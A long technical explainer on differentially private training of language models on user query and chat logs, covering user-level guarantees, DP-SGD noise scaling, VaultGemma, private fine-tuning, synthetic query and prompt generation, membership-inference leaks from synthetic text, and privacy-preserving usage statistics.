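When several people share a device, the guarantee covers them as a group. It also protects each person, though not always as strongly. In user-wise training, removing one family member's messages changes the family's clipped average instead of removing it. The sum can therefore move by up to 2C, twice the clipping limit, and the ε for that person can be up to twice the stated value. A cap on records per account also leaves less of each person's text in the training data.

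User-level privacy requires the developer to keep some link between records and people until training has finished. A developer who deletes every account number and shuffles the queries to protect users can no longer cap what each person contributes. Replacing account numbers with random codes keeps the link, but anyone who obtained the coded log could identify people from their queries, as reporters did with AOL's file.

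Secrets about other people are harder to protect. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. A guarantee that treats each email as its sender's alone doesn't account for everything that other people wrote to Bob about his operation. The paper therefore assigns each email to its sender and all its recipients. It calls two datasets neighbors if they have the same emails between the same people and differ only in the contents of emails involving one person. Bob's guarantee then covers the contents of every email he sent or received, but not who wrote to whom.

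Capping each person's records is much harder under this rule, because an email to ten colleagues counts toward eleven people's caps. Finding the largest set of records that respects every cap is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Ganesh and colleagues instead go through the records in order, from fewest people to most, and keep each one unless someone in that record has already reached the cap.

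Ganesh and colleagues tested this on the abstracts of about 1.7 million scientific papers, treating each author as a person to protect. With a cap of two papers per author, their method kept 370,019 papers, or about 22%. An exact search found a selection of only 374,663, so the cap itself caused nearly all of the loss. The method also favored papers with few authors. A model trained on the selected papers did worse than one trained on a random sample of the same size with the same noise. They compare the difference to the effect of dividing ε by at least 1.4.

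Emails and papers list the people involved, but a chatbot log usually lists only the account holder. The approach would have suited Scatter Lab's KakaoTalk messages, where both people in a conversation wrote part of the text but only one uploaded it. It would not protect Daniel, who has no account. If his mother, his grandmother and a school nurse each asked a chatbot about his epilepsy, a user-level guarantee would treat them as three separate users, and the simple bound for what they all wrote about him would be 3ε. To count Daniel as a person, the developer would first have to find everyone mentioned in every chat, and would miss some names, which is the same problem that makes redaction unreliable.

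## What does differentially private training cost?

The noise that hides one person's text also makes a model learn less accurately from everyone else's. The loss of accuracy depends on ε, the size of the log and the available computing power. A developer with a huge log and a large computing budget can keep this loss small. Others usually start with a model already trained on public text and use private training only for the log.

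### Batches, data and noise

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to a batch's summed gradients whether the batch holds a hundred queries or a hundred thousand. Suppose a log holds 10 million queries, each from a different person, and the developer trains for 10,000 steps on random batches of about 10,000 queries, with a clipping length of 1 and σ = 1. The tribunal query enters about ten batches, so it can push the weights by about 10 in any one direction. The noise from different steps partly cancels, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 100. This noise hides the tribunal query well. But if 10,000 people typed queries that push in the same direction, their combined push is about 100,000, a thousand times the noise.

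As a rough formula,

push / noise ≈ m · (B / N) · √T / σ

where m is the number of people whose queries push the same way, B is the batch size, N is the number of queries in the log and T is the number of steps.

Now suppose the developer uses batches of 100,000. Shared patterns stand out ten times more clearly, but so does the tribunal query, whose push now equals the noise. To restore the original privacy, the developer needs several times as much noise, which cancels most of the benefit. But if the log also grows to 100 million queries, each query again enters only about ten batches, and ten times as many people share each common pattern. The larger batches then improve the model without weakening anyone's privacy.

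*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same interaction using exact privacy calculations. Increasing only one of batch size, amount of data or ε soon brings diminishing returns, but increasing batch size together with either of the others steadily reduces the noise.

The noise does more harm in larger models, because every extra weight receives its own random number while clipping keeps the gradient's length fixed. With a billion weights, the total length of the noise is about 31,600 times the noise on one weight. This also makes training settings harder to choose. Developers of ordinary models can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the usual rules for doing this fail under differential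 privacy. If the large model's layers are four times as wide, the noise is twice as strong relative to the signal, so the researchers train the small model with twice the noise to match. In tests on models up to GPT-2, learning rates chosen this way did at least as well as rates tuned on each model separately. Tuning this way uses less computing power and can also reduce privacy loss, since every trial run on the real log adds to the total ε.

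### How to divide a computing budget

McKenna and colleagues wanted to know how a developer should spend a fixed amount of computing power. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise, and interpolated between the results. They estimated the cost of a training run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × steps

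A developer can therefore use compute for a larger model, larger batches or more steps. Without privacy, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, the researchers found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter usually worked better. With 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. A developer training privately has to use the compute saved on model size to process more text, mainly to dilute the noise.

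More computing power eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, a model with 114 million parameters came close to the best achievable result after about 10²⁰ operations. To do much better, the developer would need more people's data or a weaker guarantee. But even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training.

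The paper claims that better allocation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 5 to 100. The factor of 5 comes from a comparison with three fixed plans, each using 10¹⁹ operations. The best allocation matched the best of these plans with a fifth of the operations. The factor of 100 applies to the worst plan, which trains a fairly large model with batches of only 1,295 sequences. The paper states this factor without showing the result. A developer who already uses large batches should expect a reduction closer to a factor of 5.

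These laws describe pre-training, and the researchers did not test whether they hold for fine-tuning. They trained every model with batches of 1,024 and calculated the effect of larger batches. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model efficiently could require data from a billion people, about 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10.

### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these laws to train VaultGemma, an open model with about a billion parameters, released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, mostly English text from the web, code and scientific articles.

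Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of 517,989 sequences in each batch. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter. Because the batches were so large, the length of the noise was only about 4% of the greatest possible length of the average gradient. With batches of 1,024 sequences and the same σ, it would have been about 19 times that maximum. Google needed 2,048 specialized chips and cut the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches feasible.

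The report compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy. One is Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size, and the other is the largest GPT-2, from 2019. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
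| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The largest gap is on trivia, where Gemma 3 answered more than three times as many questions correctly as VaultGemma. Some of the difference probably comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older training methods rather than from privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the article announcing the model, describes its performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. This is slightly generous, since GPT-2 scored 2.5 to 13 points higher on three of the six tests used for both models.

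Google then tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50 exactly or with at most 10% of the text changed. The test detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some text. But a test of a million samples could miss a memorization rate of up to about three in a million, or some 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. For text that occurs only once, the mathematical guarantee is therefore better evidence than the test.

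The guarantee is weaker for repeated text because it counts each copy separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. By the simple bound for groups, a short document with seven copies has ε = 14. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but may output one that occurs in many. They recommend user-level privacy when a developer can tell which user each record came from, as the owner of a query log usually can.

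Google's download page for VaultGemma, *vaultgemma 1b*, describes it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy at the time of its release. It seems to have kept that position. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits Google with the first privately trained language model of a billion parameters, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pre-training.

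### Fine-tuning a public model

Private fine-tuning reduces performance less than private training from scratch because the base model has already learned grammar, common facts and how to hold a conversation, and only has to learn the specifics of the task from the log. The developer can also train a small adapter instead of the full model, so that far fewer random numbers are added during training. The loss in performance varies a lot with the task. Differential privacy barely affected the follow-up plans in the hospital-letter experiment, but in the backdoor experiment it removed most of a model's ability to solve mathematics problems.

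In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the noise much further. Fine-tuning mostly moves a model's weights along a few directions. They first fine-tune the model briefly, saving the weights at intervals, and find the 32 or 64 directions that best describe the movement. They then project each gradient onto these directions, clip it, add noise only along them, and convert the result back into changes to all the weights. For a model with 125 million weights, using 32 directions cuts the total length of the noise by a factor of about 2,000.

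They tested this on RoBERTa-base, which is that size, using four classification tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, and every private method has a stated ε of 4.

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Matching answers to questions | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.1 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| All weights | 75.9 | 78.9 | 60.0 | 33.5 |
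| LoRA | 88.8 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 43.3 |
| Another kind of adapter | 89.1 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 75.7 |
| Subspace, main result | 93.2 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| Subspace found with noise | 78.9 | 86.0 | 65.7 | 35.8 |
| Subspace from the other set of reviews | 90.1 | 90.9 | Not reported | Not reported |

The main result, in which privacy seems to reduce accuracy very little, appears to rely on directions that the researchers found without noise, using the same data they were supposed to protect. The ε = 4 guarantee would therefore not cover everything the model learned from that data. When the researchers found the directions privately, accuracy on the last task fell to 35.8%, close to guessing among three answers.

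A developer could instead find the directions on similar public data. When the directions came from the other set of film reviews, the method beat the better adapter by only one or two points. The comparison may also make ordinary private fine-tuning look worse than it is, because the researchers used batches of just 32 examples for every method.

Choosing suitable public data for the base model can also help. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose the mixture of public sources privately, using a sample of the private data. At ε = 1, this lowered perplexity by about 13% compared with an even mixture.

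### Is the public data really public?

All these savings depend on pre-training data that receives no privacy protection. The people described on a public web page may never have agreed to its use in training, or even know that the page exists. The GPT-2 experiment extracted private individuals' contact details that the model had memorized from such pages. If Daniel's mother once described his illness on an open forum, private fine-tuning on her chats would not protect that post.

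*VaultGemma*, citing work by Tramèr and colleagues, warns that calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security. The warning is sound, although Google had an interest in making it because it was releasing a privately pre-trained alternative.

Overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data can also make private fine-tuning seem to reduce performance less than it does. If the base model has already learned the supposedly private text, it will do well on that text however much noise the developer adds during fine-tuning. A fair test needs data that the base model could not have learned from.

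### Does privacy make models invent facts?

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) met this requirement by using Wikipedia articles created after 2020. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with older training data, on 20,355 articles, including 124 new articles about AI and 231 about science. They gave the model each title, asked it to write the article, and used another model to split the result into claims and check them against the original. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the original supported.

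| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Differential privacy lowered the score by between 2.5 and 6.1 points. The smaller drop on the AI articles, at ε = 16, was not statistically significant. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the scores by only 4 to 5 points, so private fine-tuning lost most or all of that gain. The privately tuned models were about as accurate as the model before fine-tuning and kept the facts it had already learned. The results therefore mainly show that the models failed to learn new facts but still wrote confident articles, which can mislead a user about a medicine whether the model forgot a fact or never learned it.

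People who checked 30 of the AI topics also found more unsupported claims from the private model. Among the articles with higher scores on the automatic test, they judged 54% of the ordinary model's claims to be supported, compared with 32% for the private model at ε = 16. The gap is much larger than on the automatic test, but it comes from few articles.

Perplexity, a common measure of quality in research on private training, can fail to reflect this loss. On many science topics, the private model had the lower (better) perplexity but wrote fewer correct claims. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this happens because noise spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They found this spreading in the fine-tuned models, and found in a much simpler model that adding noise steadily increased the number of false statements.

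The effect was larger for private pre-training. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, while Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9% and 50.4%. On the science articles, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, which predates all of them.

### Who bears the cost?

The formula at the start of this section helps to show that users in small groups lose most. In the log of 10 million queries, one person's push was a tenth of the noise, so about ten people had to share a pattern before their combined push equaled the noise. Suppose 2,000 of the log's users write in Welsh and one in 500 people asks about a certain benefit. Among millions of English speakers, thousands ask the question, and the model can easily learn from them. Only four Welsh speakers ask it, and their combined push is less than half the noise. The model might learn ordinary Welsh from the other messages and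 still answer this question badly in Welsh.

Ten people is an optimistic minimum, because it assumes that their queries all push the model in exactly the same direction. To measure how often a small model has to see a fact to learn it, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total. The training set was tiny, though, and noise does the most damage when there is little data. A model trained on a large log should be able to repeat a fact that makes up a much smaller share of the data, but no experiment here measures that share.

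Vitaly Feldman has given a theoretical reason to expect differentially private training to lose some accuracy on rare cases. Suppose 1,000 unusual requests each occur once in a log. A hundred of them represent real needs that other people will have later, and the other 900 are typing errors or one-off oddities. A single example of each isn't enough for a model to distinguish the two groups. If it memorizes none of them, it fails the people who later have one of the hundred real needs. If it memorizes the right response to each, it helps those people and loses little on the other 900, which nobody will type again. Differential privacy prevents most of this learning because it limits the effect of any one example. Feldman's argument implies that a useful model may need to memorize how to handle a case that appears only once in its training data, but not that it has to store names or exact wording.

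Measurements on other kinds of models fit this argument. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported that private training reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data. In one test, a model that classified gender from photographs was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and differential privacy had widened the gap. It is less clear how large such gaps would be for chatbot users.

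A developer can protect accuracy for a small group by accepting weaker privacy, as Google did for keyboard languages with fewer users. At a given level of privacy, accuracy on a rare need depends more on how many people have it than on what fraction of the log they make up, so a large provider can serve rare needs that a debt charity with a few hundred clients can't. Even a large provider could overlook a loss of accuracy for small groups if it measured only average accuracy, because common queries dominate the average. It would have to test small languages and unusual requests separately.

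## Can synthetic queries replace the raw log?

A developer who trains several models on a query log has to protect each of them, and every private training run adds to the total ε. The developer can instead use the log once to generate synthetic queries, then train the models on those. This approach grew out of the older problem of how a search company could publish its log without exposing users the way AOL did.

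### Publishing only common queries

In 2009, Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, described the first method with a differential privacy guarantee. It resembles a minimum-user threshold with added randomness. A program keeps the first d queries from each person, counts how often each query occurs, and adds random noise of typical size b to each count. It publishes a query only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold K. For realistic thresholds, choosing the queries this way gives a user-level guarantee of

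ε = d / b

δ = (d / 2) · e^((d − K) / b)

Publishing the counts and the number of clicks on each result costs extra.

If the program keeps one query per person and b = 1, then ε is 1, and a threshold of about 14 makes δ one in a million. Here δ is the chance that the noise lifts the tribunal query, which was typed once, over the threshold. If the program keeps 20 queries per person, b must be 20 to keep ε at 1, and the threshold rises to about 342. The company must therefore discard either most of what each person typed or nearly every unusual query.

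Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues proved in *Publishing Search Logs* (2009) that no useful method can reduce δ to zero. With δ = 0, anything the method might publish for one log must also be possible for every other log. A method that publishes "weather" when thousands of people typed it would sometimes have to publish it when nobody had, and the same would be true of every other string of words. There are so many possible strings that the false queries would far outnumber the real ones.

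With a small δ, the threshold method worked about as well in tests as older rules that protected privacy less. But both test tasks, choosing which parts of a search index to keep in memory and suggesting other wordings for a query, depend mostly on common queries. *ORCAS* (2020), a public collection of 18 million pairs of queries and clicked documents, also contains only queries that many users repeated.

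### Training a generator on the log

A language model can write queries that resemble the log without being copied from it. The usual recipe has three steps.

1. The developer takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on the log with DP-SGD.
2. This model, the generator, writes as many new queries as the developer needs.
3. The developer trains later models on the new queries by ordinary methods.

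Only the first step uses the log, so the later steps cost no further privacy.

The 2026 journal version of *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives practical reasons for preferring synthetic text to training each model privately. Staff can read, filter and label synthetic text, which they can't safely do with the log. They can also use it to train models that are too large for private training or whose software doesn't support it. The company can then delete the generator or block access to it, so an attacker can study only a fixed set of texts and can't prompt the generator to extract secrets.

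### Synthetic queries for a search engine

Retrieval models are a natural use for this recipe because DP-SGD fits them badly. Developers usually train them with a contrastive loss, which compares each query's own document with other documents. Carranza, Kurakin and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems*, used this version:

Lᵢ = −log [e^sim(qᵢ, dᵢ) / Σⱼ e^sim(qᵢ, dⱼ)]

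Here sim is the similarity between the model's lists of numbers for a query and a document, dᵢ is the document that belongs with query qᵢ, and the sum covers every document in the batch. In a batch of three pairs, suppose the bus timetable query has a similarity of 0.9 to its own page and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. Its loss is about 0.67. Replacing the third page with one that has a similarity of 0.8 raises the loss to 0.88, even though the timetable query and its own page have not changed.

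DP-SGD assumes that each example affects only its own gradient. With this loss, one pair can affect every gradient in the batch. If the program clips each gradient to length C in a batch of 32, removing one pair could in the worst case move the sum by 63C, because the pair's own gradient contributes up to C and each of the other 31 can change by up to 2C. The noise would have to grow accordingly. The calculation also needs memory that grows with the square of the batch size.

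Carranza and colleagues avoided these problems by applying differential privacy only to a query generator. They used MS MARCO, a public dataset of about 533,000 query-document pairs sampled from Bing's search logs, and privately fine-tuned T5 models to generate each query from its document. They then used these models to generate a new query for each document, and trained a retrieval model on the original documents paired with the new queries.

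The table compares this model with one trained on the real queries. The first figure in each cell is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The second is how often the right document appeared in those ten.

| Guarantee | Synthetic queries | Real queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259; 41.9% | 0.253; 41.0% |
| ε = 16 | 0.203; 33.4% | 0.052; 8.6% |
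| ε = 8 | 0.191; 32.0% | 0.039; 6.5% |
| ε = 3 | 0.183; 31.1% | 0.023; 3.9% |

At ε = 3, models trained on synthetic queries kept about 72% of the ranking quality that ordinary training on real queries achieved, while direct private training kept 9%. This gap may overstate the advantage of synthetic queries, because the researchers call their direct method naive and report only one run of each model. They also say memory limits forced them to use batches of 32 for direct private training, but they list the same batch size for their other retrieval models, so small batches may not explain the gap.

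The noise made the generated queries worse. For a page about the cast of a Mickey Mouse show, the generator trained without differential privacy produced "the Mickey Mouse show cast". At ε = 8 the query was "what is in this series?", and at ε = 3 it was "what is in this code for dfr1". A generator with 3 billion parameters produced queries much closer to the real ones than one with 220 million, but retrieval quality at ε = 3 rose only from 0.183 to 0.185. How closely synthetic queries resemble real ones is therefore a poor guide to how useful they will be.

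On eleven other search datasets, the model trained on synthetic queries at ε = 16 usually came close to the one trained on real queries, and beat it on two. The models had not trained on any of these datasets, so the real queries gave less of an advantage there.

Carranza and colleagues also tested the generator with canaries containing random ten-digit numbers. Without differential privacy, it leaked 67% of the numbers that occurred ten times in the training data and all of those that occurred 100 times. At ε = 16 it leaked none. The paper describes the numbers as part of the documents, which the generator receives as input, so the experiment tests query leakage less directly than one with secrets in the queries.

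The guarantee covers the queries but not the documents. That is reasonable for a fixed collection of public pages, but the choice of pages in a real log reveals what people clicked. If one of the pages is a tribunal notice about Marlow and Pell Carpets, its presence suggests that somebody looked for it, whatever query the generator writes for it. A developer could avoid this by generating queries for pages chosen without using the log.

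### Synthetic prompts for a chatbot

Private training of a chatbot doesn't stop employees and contractors from reading users' prompts to write or rate replies. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found at least a thousand sensitive passages in about 12,000 real prompts from a public collection, even though its publishers had tried to remove conversations with personal information. They proposed giving the workers who write or rate replies synthetic prompts instead.

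Their log was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations with various chatbots. After removing duplicates, non-English prompts and all the replies, they had about 200,000 prompts and used 180,000 of them for training. They privately fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these and used it to generate a million new prompts.

The new prompts covered topics in different proportions from the real ones, so Yu and colleagues added a second step. They sorted the synthetic prompts into 1,000 groups by meaning, and counted how many real prompts were closest to each group. They added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count and kept

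prompts kept from a group = T · (real prompts closest to it + noise) / N

where T is the number of synthetic prompts wanted and N is the number of real ones. Suppose both are 180,000. If 900 real prompts are closest to a group about Python programming and the noise is 8, the program keeps 908 synthetic prompts from that group. If three are closest to another group and the noise is −6, it keeps none.

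This step adds little privacy loss because each real prompt changes one count by one. It raised the total ε from 5.94 to 5.98 and the similarity between the synthetic and real prompts from 0.912 to 0.975, where 1 means the same distribution.

To test the result, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write replies to the real and synthetic prompts, then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the prompts and replies. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of a baseline trained on FLAN, a public collection of language exercises. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

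| Training prompts | Guarantee | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 68.9 |
| Real, with private training | ε = 5.94 | 60.7 |
| Synthetic, before resampling | ε = 5.94 | 62.7 |
| Synthetic, resampled | ε = 2.91 | 65.6 |
| Synthetic, resampled | ε = 5.98 | 67.8 |

The resampled prompts were nearly as useful as the real ones. At ε = 2.91, they were also more useful than synthetic prompts that had a much weaker privacy guarantee and had not been resampled. Yu and colleagues suggest that private training on real prompts did worse because it also had to protect the replies, which are usually much longer. Another possible reason is that the synthetic prompts came from a model with 13 billion parameters, while the model trained directly on real prompts had 7 billion.

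Synthetic prompts also worked about as well as real ones for reinforcement learning with a smaller model. The reward model in that experiment was trained on public preference data, so the result doesn't show whether a developer could learn from users' own ratings in this way.

The stated ε covers the final generator and the counts, but not the trial runs the researchers used to choose their settings. It also applies to each prompt separately rather than to all of a person's prompts together.

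### Cheaper ways to produce synthetic text

Private fine-tuning of a large generator takes a lot of compute. If the privacy guarantee is for each person, it also typically needs records from at least tens of thousands of people, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data*. Several other methods avoid private fine-tuning.

Private prediction uses an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights. Suppose a program puts 100 real queries into 100 separate prompts, each asking the model for a similar query. For the next token, the model produces a set of scores for each prompt. The program limits each score to between −5 and 5, averages the 100 sets, and picks a token at random according to the averages. If a missing query counts as a score of 0, adding or removing one real query changes each average by at most 0.05 and a token's probability by a factor of at most e^0.1. The privacy loss is therefore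 ε = 0.1 per token, or 0.8 for a synthetic query of eight tokens.

The privacy loss adds up if the program generates more synthetic queries from the same 100 real ones. Ten synthetic queries would have a total ε of 8 by simple addition. The program can avoid this by using each real query only once, but then a log of 10 million queries produces only 100,000 synthetic ones.

Private evolution also leaves the model unchanged. The model first writes many candidate queries without using the log. A program then matches each real query to the candidate closest in meaning, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. The model writes variations on the candidates with the highest noisy counts, and the process repeats. Because the log is used only to compute these counts, a company can use a model available only through an online service, provided it does the counting on its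 own computers. But the method can select only from what the model writes, and one or two matches can't be distinguished from noise.

In 2025, Google researchers described a compromise between these methods and a large generator. They trained a model with about 140 million parameters on public text to write about a given topic, then privately fine-tuned it on the protected data. A noisy count of topics in that data determined how much text the model wrote about each. The model is about a hundredth the size of the generator Yu and colleagues used, so private training takes much less compute.

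*How to DP-fy Your Data* concludes that private fine-tuning still gives the best synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power, but a debt charity with a few hundred clients doesn't have enough of either.

Such a charity could instead use synthetic text generated without its log. Google has done this for Gboard by having a large language model select public web text and rewrite it to read like messages typed on a phone. The keyboard's small models train first on this text and then, with differential privacy, on data from users' phones. The first stage can't leak what users typed because it doesn't use that data, although the large model might still reproduce private details from its own training data.

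Text made this way may not match what users really ask, and the developer can't tell without comparing it to real data. A mismatch can make the trained model worse. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on synthetic prompts beat one trained on public FLAN exercises in about two thirds of comparisons. But FLAN was not designed to imitate chatbot users, so text written for that purpose might do better.

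### Synthetic text made without differential privacy

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic text protects the training data from an attacker who sees only that text. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B without differential privacy on about 43,000 film review excerpts, and separately on 120,000 news items. Each model then generated as many new texts as it had trained on.

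The researchers had made 1,000 canaries, added about half of them to the training data 12 times each, and tried to tell which half they had used. Their best attack counted pairs of neighboring words in the synthetic text and estimated

p(word | previous word) = (times the pair occurs + 1) / (times the previous word occurs + V)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole canary, which the attacker compares with its score on synthetic text from reference models.

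Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and "maternity" occurs 200 times in a synthetic log. The estimate for "maternity tribunal" is 4/10,200 if "tribunal" follows "maternity" three times, and 1/10,200 if it never does. One such difference is weak evidence, but a long text contains many pairs.

The paper's headline AUROCs are 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. Its detailed results range from 0.62 to 0.74 for the reviews and from 0.65 to 0.68 for the news, depending on the canaries. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities reached at least 0.91 in every case. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

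The leak involved hardly any copying. In one test on the reviews with 50-word canaries, the synthetic text contained an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs if the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 if it had not. Eight-word runs from a canary almost never appeared. A company could find no copied messages in its synthetic log and still reveal whose messages it had used.

The most bizarre canaries are the easiest to detect in the model itself, but they left almost no trace in the synthetic text because the generator was unlikely to produce anything like them. In the review data, the canaries easiest to detect from the synthetic text began like ordinary text and ended unusually, though this pattern was less clear in the news data. The insurance letter has this form, since many people ask for an appeal letter but few go on to mention Daniel, his epilepsy and the rent. An audit that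 used only random strings would underestimate the risk to such messages.

This was a worst-case test. The attacker had four reference models trained on the same data apart from the canaries, and every canary appeared many times. A query typed once would be much harder to detect. The experiment still disproves the idea that synthetic text is private just because nobody typed it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls this idea a common and dangerous misconception.

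### Mistakes that weaken the guarantee

Differential privacy protects the logged queries only if it covers everything the company derives from the log. If an engineer chooses example prompts from the log by hand, or trains a topic classifier on it without noise, the synthetic text can reveal information that the stated ε doesn't account for. *How to DP-fy Your Data* therefore advises developers to examine every component of the generator.

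The guide also recommends recording where each synthetic dataset came from and how the company uses it. Otherwise two teams could each make a synthetic log from the same queries without realizing that their values of ε add up.

Protecting each conversation separately is also a mistake if people repeat information across conversations. In the guide's example, a customer's account number comes up in several chats with a banking assistant. The guide recommends testing synthetic text for leaks before use, even when the generator has a formal privacy guarantee.

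### When a company needs only statistics

A company doesn't need a synthetic log to learn what people use its chatbot for. Anthropic's Clio system has a language model summarize conversations without private details, groups similar ones, and releases descriptions of the large groups. Its privacy protection depends on how well the model follows its instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with a differential privacy guarantee.

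Urania also groups conversations by meaning, but adds noise when it chooses the center of each group and when it counts the group's members. It skips groups with a low noisy count. In the remaining groups, a language model labels each sampled conversation with up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to another language model, which writes the group's description. That model never receives the conversations, so it can't copy a sentence from them.

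Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, then measured what share of Clio's topics Urania also found. Without noise, Urania found 90.7% of them. It found 72.3% with the weakest privacy guarantee and 7.8% with the strongest, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The total ε across all stages is about 17 for the weakest guarantee and 5 for the strongest. Even the strongest is fairly loose, and it protects a single conversation rather than all of a person's conversations.

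A language model comparing the descriptions chose Urania's over the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time. These comparisons provide little information about the missing topics, since a clear description of a common topic can win even when rare topics have no description. When the model scored the descriptions separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Google has since used Urania to study image-generation prompts, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). That paper goes too far in claiming that the summaries will not contain private data even if the keywords do. The guarantee limits the effect of any one conversation, so a name that occurs in hundreds of conversations could still become a frequent keyword if it was on the list.

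### What a synthetic log leaves out

Rare requests are the first to disappear from a synthetic log. In Yu and colleagues' resampling, the noise was about as large as the count for a topic with ten prompts, so the synthetic set could omit such a topic or greatly exaggerate it. It would probably contain no queries like those from the four Welsh speakers who ask about a benefit. Direct private training has the same weakness, but a synthetic log passes the gap on to every model trained on it. If the company has deleted the raw log, it also cannot find out which topics are missing.

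Links between one person's queries disappear too, unless the developer preserves them. *Differentially Private Search Log Sanitization with Optimal Output Utility* (2011) points out that lists of total counts can't support personalized suggestions or research on how people search, because they don't show which queries came from the same user. A generator trained on separate queries has the same limitation. It might produce "sertraline while breastfeeding" and a question about maternity pay, but it can't show how often the same person asks both.

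Summaries can also lose such connections. According to *SHIP* (2026), most existing private methods for discovering categories in text handle each attribute separately. They might count the people who ask about epilepsy and the people who ask about rent arrears, but not the people who ask about both.

A developer could train the generator on whole search histories to preserve these links. Each person would then contribute one long record, and the guarantee would cover everything in it. But there would be far fewer records than queries, and the generator would have to learn much more complicated patterns despite the noise.

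Long conversations present the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues used only the users' prompts, so their synthetic set contains no exchanges in which a user rejects a draft and explains why. A generator could write a message like the one to the insurer, and a chatbot could answer it. A model could also invent a follow-up request, and an annotator could rate the new draft. But the woman knew what her insurer had refused when she asked for a firmer tone and gave the new draft a thumbs-up. Neither the model nor the annotator can supply her judgment of whether the letter was what she needed.
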